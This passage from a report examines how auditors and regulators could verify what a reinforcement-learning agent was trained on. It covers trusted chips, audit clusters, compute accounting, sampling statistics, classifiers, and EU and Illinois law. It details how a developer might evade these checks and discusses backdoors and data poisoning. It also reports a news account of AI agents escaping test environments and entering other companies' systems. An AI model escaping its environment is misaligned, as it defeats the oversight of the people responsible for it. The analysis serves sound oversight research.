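It is also hard for the firmware to find the weights in the chip's memory, because different programs store them in different places. The same chips run other work, such as climate models, and nobody has a straightforward way to tell it apart from training. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips for now, so the guarantee covers only the chips that the developer allows inspectors to monitor.

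### A cluster that neither side controls alone

The trusted computer in the last step is an *isolated audit cluster*, a small group of chips with no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. The auditor supplies the hashes and tests, and the developer supplies the weights and data. The cluster checks whether the developer's files match the hashes, runs the tests, and outputs "passed" or "failed".

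*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides responsibility for such a cluster between the auditor and the developer. The auditor provides and guards the hardware so that it can trust the results. The developer supervises the people who use the hardware and controls everything that leaves the building. Three hundred pass-or-fail results reveal at most 300 bits, whereas a model with 7 billion weights takes up 112 billion bits at 16-bit precision.

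For a developer that wants to keep its episodes secret, this looks much more practical than a zero-knowledge proof of the whole run. The auditor could replay 300 of the 10,000 updates, read back their 30,000 episodes, and run a classifier on all one million, without any person seeing an episode. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI system could act as the auditor, designing new tests in response to what it found. Its memory could then be wiped, unlike a human inspector's. They say it is unclear when AI systems will be reliable enough for this.

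The cluster needs the same type of chip that the developer used, unless the developer's training gives identical results on different chips. Shavit expects maintaining compatible clusters to be quite challenging. If the auditor and developer are from rival states, the auditor might also distrust chips from a supplier in the developer's country. The cluster can test only the files that the developer brings to it.

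### What a trusted chip can sign

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a chip that can sign a statement about which program it ran, using a secret key that the chip's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. *Secure boot* prevents the chip from starting with unapproved system software. Together, they could produce a certificate for each update that identifies, by hash, the program that ran, the weights and episodes it took in, and the weights it produced. A second kind of certificate could record which policy, world model and seed generated a batch.

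These certificates would cover every round instead of a sample and would reveal only hashes. In that respect they resemble zero-knowledge proofs, but the chip only has to sign what it did, so the developer avoids the enormous amount of computation needed to prove each step. However, the auditor has to trust the chip. Liu and Sharma's obfuscated monitoring program could also run on such a chip. The auditor would then have to assume that the developer can't break the chip, rather than that the developer can't imitate the program.

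The signature doesn't show that the program is harmless or that a file contains what its label claims. It also doesn't show that the chip did nothing else, because a developer can throw away the certificates for training it wants to hide. Baker and colleagues propose several ways to prevent this. The chip could keep a permanent count of the certificates it has issued. If the developer hands over 10,000 certificates and the counter stands at 10,200, the auditor knows 200 are missing. Another option is *offline licensing*, in which a chip slows down or stops unless it regularly receives confirmation that the auditor has its certificates.

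The developer could also start the chip with different software that issues no certificates, so switching off secure boot must be detectable. Or it could train on unmonitored chips connected to monitored ones. To prevent that, the chips would have to check one another's certificates.

Generated experience creates a further problem because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a program can generate synthetic data inside the cluster, where a log of everything that enters and leaves would miss it. The monitoring software therefore has to track what passes between the chips, and recognise weights and training data even if the developer has disguised them as something else.

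Major chip designers, including NVIDIA, Google and Huawei, have built or announced protected computing features for their AI chips. A limited open-source version of the certificates exists. The UK AI Security Institute has used some of these features in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined. Such tests take far less computation than training a large model.

Trusted hardware has a poor security record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's trusted hardware technologies, and a case in which a graduate student with a laptop defeated a certified security component. These technologies mostly protect customers from a cloud company or an outside intruder. Protecting an audit is harder because the party being audited owns the chips and can take them apart. Shavit accepts that a well-resourced owner with unlimited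 access could defeat the protections, and relies on inspectors to find the physical damage afterwards.

Flaws in a chip's hardware usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million data-centre chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so they also consider separate devices that auditors could attach to existing machines. Petrie and Aarne described one such proposal, *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, in 2025. According to Baker and colleagues, devices that both sides have examined would intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work, as the network taps in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design do. Earlier versions put the whole server in a tamper-proof case that would block forbidden work. The separate device can be designed more simply and securely than an AI chip, but capturing all the traffic between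 individual chips would require manufacturers to redesign the parts that connect them.

### Adding up the computation

*Compute accounting* compares how much work the developer's chips did with how much the developer declares. If 1,000 chips ran for 30 days, the developer has 720,000 chip-hours to explain. The auditor can count these with electricity meters on the servers. Estimating how many chip-hours the declared training should have taken is harder, because chips never reach their theoretical top speed. Baker and colleagues report that *utilisation*, the share of that speed a chip achieves, ranges from under 1% to around 90% depending on the work.

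Suppose the declared training would take exactly 720,000 chip-hours at 40% utilisation. If the developer actually achieved 50%, it needed only 576,000 and had 144,000 left for secret training, although the accounts appear to balance. If the auditor assumed 50% to guard against this, a developer that achieved only 40% would seem to be hiding a fifth of its computation.

The auditor could instead estimate the number of operations from the chips' power draw, but the power used per operation depends on the type of calculation, the temperature and the chip design. The auditor could also compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern that the declared program should produce. This might reveal a change of program even when the totals agree. Baker and colleagues leave open whether a developer could finish its declared work in less time while preserving the expected pattern.

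### Why reinforcement learning leaves more room to hide

A small error in measuring a run's total computation can be large relative to the part used for weight updates. Suppose the running example uses 100 units of computation, with 80 for generating episodes and 20 for the 10,000 updates. If the auditor can measure the total to within 5%, up to 5 units can go unnoticed, which is a quarter of the computation for updates and enough for 2,500 more. If the developer had trained on a fixed dataset, with all 100 units going to 10,000 updates, the same margin would be enough for only 500 more.

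The ratio is realistic. At INTELLECT-2's ratio of 4.5 to 1, a 5% margin would allow 27.5% more updates.

These figures apply to a developer that already has data for the secret updates. If it had to generate new episodes using the usual amount of compute, 5 units would be enough for only 500 rounds. But the developer might already have recordings of break-ins, or episodes left over from another project.

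A developer can also easily overstate the computation it used for generation. If it could produce its declared episodes with 25% less computation than the auditor expected, it would have 20 units left over, enough for another 10,000 updates. It could do this without falsifying any episodes. For example, a small model could draft each stretch of text, and the declared policy could check the whole stretch at once and correct any token it would have chosen differently. Baker and colleagues recognise the general problem that a developer might declare outputs it can predict with less computation than it would take to run the model in the usual way. A developer could also claim to have generated and discarded episodes that never existed, which is another reason to make it commit to discarded episodes.

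An auditor could reduce the margin by requiring the developer to run updates and generation on separate machines. A 5% error in measuring the update machines would be 1 unit, or 500 updates. The developer could still hide 4 units on the generating machines, but those machines only need to receive new weights and send back episodes, so the auditor could insist on connections too slow for large-scale training. Shavit suggests similar restrictions for chips exempt from monitoring. Even with slow connections, the developer could train a model that fits on a single machine.

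### Combining several kinds of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. In principle, each could detect violations alone, so if one layer failed, the others could still detect them.

| Layer | How it could reveal unrecorded training | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Missing certificates or unexplained snapshots | Chip owners may be able to defeat them |
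| Network taps | Traffic that the declared work can't explain | Complete coverage needs redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | More computation than the declared work needs | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | An employee reports the training | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews with staff | Answers that conflict with the record | Staff may lie convincingly |
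| National intelligence | Intercepted messages or human sources | Hard for third parties to confirm |

If two independent layers each have a 70% chance of catching secret training at a known site, together they have a 91% chance. But a developer will train in secret wherever it is least likely to be caught. If only one layer covers hidden sites, and it has a 30% chance of finding one, the developer will use a hidden site.

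To address hidden sites, Shavit proposes tracking every advanced chip from factory to owner. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips suitable for efficient training. But companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of these chips, and governments may be unable to locate many of them.

Baker and colleagues' working paper, which draws on 18 expert interviews, concludes that the layers based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Developers could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The paper gives no dates for when the layers might be ready. Reuel and colleagues also list verifying what chips were used for and making them tamper-resistant as open problems. They warn that the same monitoring could let someone spy on legitimate chip users.

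Employees may notice things that meters can't measure. An engineer might remember that machines recorded as idle one weekend were busy. Large projects have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But a few hundred extra updates might take only a handful of people, and that number could shrink as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

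Baker and colleagues limit their claims to activities that use thousands of chips for several months. They consider verifying a rule about 90% of a leading model's training data to be within scope, but not necessarily a rule about 100% of it, because a developer could break a 100% rule with very little computation.

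## What an auditor or regulator could conclude

A valid proof that an episode went into training doesn't show what the model learned from it. Suppose the agent in the running example breaks into a simulated server. The update makes break-ins more likely if the episode earns a higher reward than the others in its group, and less likely if it earns a lower one. The episode's text is the same in both cases, so an auditor has to see the rewards too. Even with the rewards, some episodes are ambiguous. For example, administrators routinely scan networks for open ports, but such a scan is also often the first step of an attack.

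The auditor and the developer therefore have to agree on a definition before counting. They might flag any episode in which the agent enters a system without permission and earns an above-average reward. Someone then has to apply the definition to a million episodes. At 10,000 tokens each, they contain roughly 7.5 billion words, which would take one full-time reader about 280 years.

To learn about the contents without making them public, an auditor under a duty of secrecy can read a random sample, or the developer can run an agreed classifier on the episodes and prove what it output. Neither method is routine yet, and Reuel and colleagues list both private access to datasets and verifiable audits as open problems.

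### Opening a random sample

The auditor picks 10,000 of the million episode numbers at random. For each one, the developer reveals the episode, its reward and its salt, along with an inclusion proof. Ten people could read the sample in a little over three months. Suppose they flag nothing.

If a record of $N$ episodes contains $K$ that fit the definition, a random sample of $n$ misses all of them with probability

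$$\prod_{i=0}^{K-1}\frac{N-n-i}{N-i} \approx \left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^K$$

Here that is about $0.99^K$, or 4.9% for 300 break-ins. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the record contains at most about 300 break-ins, or 0.03% of the total. If there were more, a sample this clean would occur less than 5% of the time.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives a much weaker bound. It says that the true share exceeds the sampled share by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this to 5% gives

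$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}} \approx 1.2\%$$

or about 12,000 episodes. The inequality has to hold for any quantity between 0 and 1, however widely it varies, so it makes no use of the fact that the auditor found nothing at all. If 1.2% of the episodes really were break-ins, the chance of a clean sample would be about $10^{-52}$. Hoeffding's bound is useful when a classifier gives each episode a score between 0 and 1, but for a yes-or-no count the auditor should use the exact method.

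Even the exact bound does not rule out a backdoor. A record with 100 break-ins, the number of episodes in one update, would pass 37% of the time, and a record with ten would pass 90%. The auditor would have to open about a quarter of the record to lower the bound to ten episodes.

Replay and content checks need separate random samples, because replayed episodes come in whole batches. Suppose an auditor replays 300 random updates, which together contain 30,000 episodes. If all 100 break-ins are in one batch, the auditor has a 3% chance of seeing them. Drawing 30,000 episodes one by one from the whole record would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

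The auditor must draw the sample of episodes after the developer has committed to the whole record, because a developer that knew in advance which positions would be sampled could put harmless episodes there. The draw must also come from a source the developer can't influence, and the developer must get only one draw, or it could keep asking for another until a clean sample came up.

A developer might also claim to have lost the files for an awkward episode, so the auditor should count every episode the developer can't open as a break-in. Twenty missing files out of 10,000 would raise the upper bound from about 300 episodes to about 2,900, which gives the developer a strong reason to keep good backups.

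If the program trains on some episodes many times, the auditor should sample from the list of uses, so that an episode used a thousand times is a thousand times as likely to be drawn. The auditor should also sample discarded episodes separately, because a developer can steer training by choosing which episodes to keep.

All this assumes that a person can read the episodes. If they are lists of numbers inside a world model, as in DreamerV2, the auditor needs a decoder to turn them into pictures. The developer usually builds the decoder, so the auditor should first test it on recordings whose contents are known.

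### Running an agreed classifier

A classifier can check all million episodes, so there is no sampling error. The auditor and developer first agree on the classifier, identified by its hash. The developer then proves in zero knowledge that it ran this program on every committed episode and that the program flagged a given number of them, such as zero. The auditor learns only that number. The proof would take millions of GPU-hours at the speeds given earlier if the classifier were the size of a small language model. Running the classifier on an isolated audit cluster would take far fewer.

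The proof can't correct the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the classifier catches 80% of break-ins. If it replaces human readers on the random sample and flags nothing, the upper bound rises from 300 break-ins to 300 / 0.8, or 375. If it runs on the whole record and its misses are independent of one another, it would miss both of two break-ins only 4% of the time, so a count of zero would be stronger evidence than any sample.

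The misses probably aren't independent, though, because a disguise that gets past the classifier once will tend to get past it every time. A developer that has the classifier during training can exploit this by generating 500 break-ins, deleting the 400 or so that the classifier flags, and training on the rest. The classifier would then catch none of the break-ins used in training, even though it catches 80% of ordinary ones.

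To prevent this, the auditor could publish only a salted hash of the classifier before training, and reveal the program once the developer has committed to the record. The developer would want protection too, because a malicious auditor could use a classifier that flags episodes containing a particular trade secret to find out whether the developer uses it. The two sides could agree in advance on how many classifiers the auditor may run and what they may look for.

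If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless episodes, a record with 100 break-ins will produce about 10,080 flags, of which 80 are real. An auditor could learn almost nothing from the count alone, since a record with no break-ins would produce about 10,000 flags. But the classifier is very useful if the auditor can read the flagged episodes. Reading them all would turn up about 80 break-ins, whereas reading 10,000 random episodes would turn up one on average. An auditor with time for both should read some of each, because the random sample may contain a kind of break-in that the classifier doesn't recognise.

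### Could a developer credibly prove what shaped its model?

A developer that says it can prove this needs six premises.

Published roots and independent witnesses make it close to certain that nobody has changed the record since training. The developer could have written false entries in the first place, but those entries would still have to pass a comparison with the weights. A false entry that the developer has committed to is also easier to punish, because the developer can't later claim it was a draft.

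An auditor can use exact replay to confirm that training on the recorded batches produced the weights, but only for the updates it checks. If it replays 300 of 10,000 updates at random, it has a 97% chance of missing a single false one. The remaining 3% chance of being caught deters only a developer whose penalty would be more than 33 times its gain. Replaying every update is better. In reinforcement learning, this takes less computation than it might seem, because much of the original computation goes into generating episodes, which the auditor doesn't have to repeat. At INTELLECT-2's ratio of generation to training computation, replaying every update would take about 18% of the original run's computation, plus whatever exact arithmetic adds.

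*The declared policy and world model generated the batches.* An auditor can rule out handwritten text by using public seeds and reading episodes back. But the developer built the world model, and could have trained it to produce episodes that teach whatever the developer wanted. Those lessons would appear in the committed episodes, where the auditor can look for them. This works for break-ins, but less well for a lesson that the developer spreads thinly over thousands of ordinary-looking episodes.

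*Nothing else trained the model.* An auditor can establish this for the run itself by checking every link from the starting weights to the deployed ones, while an auditor who only samples the links also needs evidence about chips, electricity and staff. Either way, if the starting weights came from a general language model, the agent may already have learned a good deal about breaking into computers from that model's original training text. The developer can avoid this objection only by making the narrower claim that it can account for what this run added.

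Crude or frequent misconduct in the episodes seems much harder to hide from an auditor who uses both a random sample and a classifier, particularly if the auditor chooses the classifier after the developer commits to the records. A random sample alone could miss a few hundred break-ins, and a classifier alone could miss well-disguised ones. A developer that needs only a few dozen episodes and has skilled people to disguise them still has a fair chance of escaping both checks.

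An auditor cannot conclude from the record that the contents of the episodes explain how the model behaves. The record shows what the training program consumed, but not how it affected the model, and in reinforcement learning even retraining without an episode wouldn't isolate that episode's effect. The auditor can test the finished agent and use the record to decide what to test for, but the results won't show which episode caused a behaviour.

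Without the last premise, the developer can still argue more narrowly that this run trained the agent on these episodes, and that at most a small, stated share of them are break-ins of a recognisable kind.

### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of any general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the summary's format. The summary must cover all stages of training, including fine-tuning and alignment, so it includes reinforcement learning.

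In the form's section on synthetic data, the provider states whether it trained the model directly on the outputs of another AI model and, if so, whether those outputs were text, images or something else. It names any general-purpose models on the market that it used to generate them. It must also give some information about any other models it used, including its own unreleased ones. This includes a general description of their training data where this is known and people need it to exercise their legal rights.

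If the agent in the running example counted as a general-purpose model, its developer would tick "yes" and "text" in this section and briefly describe its world model. Elsewhere, the form covers the general types of content in the training data, but not individual items or the exact mix of sources. The developer could probably fill in the form truthfully without mentioning break-ins.

The wording also fits some generated experience poorly. A model that practises mathematics on its own answers, scored by a fixed program, isn't obviously training on the outputs of *another* AI model. The provider would presumably describe this data in the catch-all section, which covers any data that doesn't belong elsewhere.

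The form's size categories are very broad. The million episodes contain about 10 billion tokens, which puts them in the category from 1 billion to 10 trillion. Providers may leave "dynamic datasets" out of the estimate, and a developer could argue that episodes generated during training count as one.

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, may check that the provider has filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether the provider trained on a specific work or other item. The summary is therefore the provider's own description, with no evidence attached. The form has optional comment fields, and the Commission allows providers to disclose more than the minimum. A provider could enter its 64-character Merkle root in one of these fields, which would publicly commit it to its training episodes by the day the model went on sale.

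The AI Office can ask for more in private. Under Annex XI of the Act, the technical documentation covers the type and origin of the training data, the number of data points, and how the provider obtained and selected them. It also covers training time and the amount of computation, which an inspector could compare with electricity records. These details come from the Annex as it stood before amendments in July 2026, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*.

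These duties have been enforceable since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that fails to publish a proper summary can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market.

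The Commission can examine models as well as paperwork. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives the legal text, which lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the information it has is insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk, and lets the Commission appoint independent experts to do the work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the access that it may demand:

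- the model's source code and weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the means to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs
- any level of access that the provider's own employees have

The Commission can also make the provider stop logging what the evaluators do, so that the provider can't learn which tests they ran.

The list doesn't mention training data, but it is open-ended, so the Commission might argue that access at an employee's level includes the stored episodes. A developer could reply that a power to examine a model doesn't extend to the data used to train it.

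The regulation requires documents sent to the Commission to carry a qualified electronic signature, which is the closest it comes to a cryptographic requirement. The signature identifies the sender and reveals any later change to the document, but a developer could still sign a false description of its training.

So far, the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese news report from November, describes a further round of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after some of their agents escaped from test environments and entered other companies' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests concerned outside testing, monitoring and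 the incidents themselves, but she didn't mention training records.

Virkkunen also said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, even an honest developer's log may have gaps. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, an undated German report on the Commission's questions, says the Commission had found no infringement at that point. It adds that experts think the Act doesn't apply to these incidents, because it generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission representative disagreed, saying the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. It could be similarly unclear whether the Act applies to an agent that practises break-ins during training.

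### Audits under Illinois law

In the United States, Illinois has gone furthest towards outside checks. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than $10^{26}$ operations, including those used for reinforcement learning. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the comparable laws in California and New York don't require independent audits.

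The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on its safety framework, a published document about how it handles catastrophic risks. The act doesn't require the auditor to verify training data, but it entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the job. If a developer promised in its framework to keep a committed record of every training run, the auditor would have grounds to check that it had. The act also forbids large developers to make materially false statements about following their frameworks, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could therefore make a voluntary promise to keep records more credible by putting it in the framework, since lying about keeping that promise could then have legal consequences.

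The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The act tries to limit this conflict of interest by banning other financial ties between them and payment that depends on the result. State officials receive a redacted copy of the report, and when they ask for access, the developer may still make redactions to protect trade secrets or security. Most of what an auditor learned about secret episodes would probably stay with the auditor.

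Neither the European rules described above nor the Illinois act's rules on audits and reporting require a developer to keep a hash chain, commit to its training data or prove what it trained on.

### Getting the data from a public trust

An auditor would have less to verify if the training data came from someone other than the developer. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national data trust, a public body that would collect text and images from the internet and license them to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. The trust is mainly meant to spread the profits from AI and give the public a say in how developers use its data. To have this leverage over developers, the trust would need to know that its licensees trained on nothing else, so the proposal includes three checks.

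The trust would secretly plant pairs of inputs and answers in its data to show that a developer used it. A model that trained on the data should give the planted answer to the planted input. The idea comes from research on data poisoning, in which changing 0.01% of a set of captioned images was enough to make a model give a chosen caption to a chosen picture. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can plant pairs that are hard to find, easy to learn and harmless to the model. A developer could also pass this test by training on both the trust's data and its own.

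They propose proof-of-learning to show that the developer used nothing else, and acknowledge that it has no formal guarantee. Later attacks on the protocol make that a serious weakness, although exact replay could replace proof-of-learning. The hosting company would compare the deployed model's hash with the trust's to show that it is the model that passed. This check fails if the developer runs the model on its own machines. In that case, if the trust had a copy of the approved weights, it could send the model secret test inputs and compare the probabilities in its answers with those the approved weights produce.

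Generated data undermines the plan in two ways. First, a trust would lose bargaining power if developers came to depend less on human data. Chan and colleagues foresaw this and argued for setting up a trust early. Second, the trust can't supply episodes that are generated only during training. It could still supply the recordings that a world model learns from, which would fill a gap in the developer's own proof, because only the maker or keeper of a recording can vouch for it.

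### The case for ordinary inspection

Chan and colleagues expect developers to be reluctant to hand over weights and training transcripts. They suggest that the trust could do its checks in secret or hire outside verifiers who are legally bound to confidentiality. The same arrangement would work without a trust, with inspectors reading what they need at the developer's offices and leaving without copies.

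Existing law already provides many of the rules needed to keep auditors independent and protect confidential material. The European Commission must consider whether an expert has had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months, and its experts must keep business secrets and follow security procedures. Illinois lets developers restrict auditors' notes and copies and require them to read material on the premises.

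Inspection is also far cheaper than zero-knowledge proofs of a whole run, and it needs no new mathematics. Inspectors can follow up on what they find, which a classifier fixed in advance can't do. If an episode labelled as network maintenance looks odd, they can open the ones around it, read the task description and ask the engineer who wrote it. They are also better able to judge ambiguous cases, such as whether a port scan was part of an attack.

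The main drawback of inspection is that the developer has to trust the inspectors. An inspector who learns a training method can't be made to forget it and may later work for a competitor. Rival states would be especially unwilling to take that risk, so they have more reason to pay for isolated clusters and zero-knowledge proofs than a company dealing with a regulator in a country where courts enforce secrecy.

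Inspectors can't read a million episodes either, so the same sampling limits apply to them. Without a commitment made during training, they also can't know that the files they are shown are the ones the developer trained on. The least burdensome good arrangement therefore seems to be for the developer to publish a salted Merkle root for each round, and for the auditor to later choose the sample and replay updates on site.

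For this to work, the inspectors need to run their own software on a machine they trust, because a developer's program could display "match" whatever the files contained. They also need to bring the published roots with them. A rule against copying shouldn't prevent this, since the roots are public and reveal nothing about the episodes.
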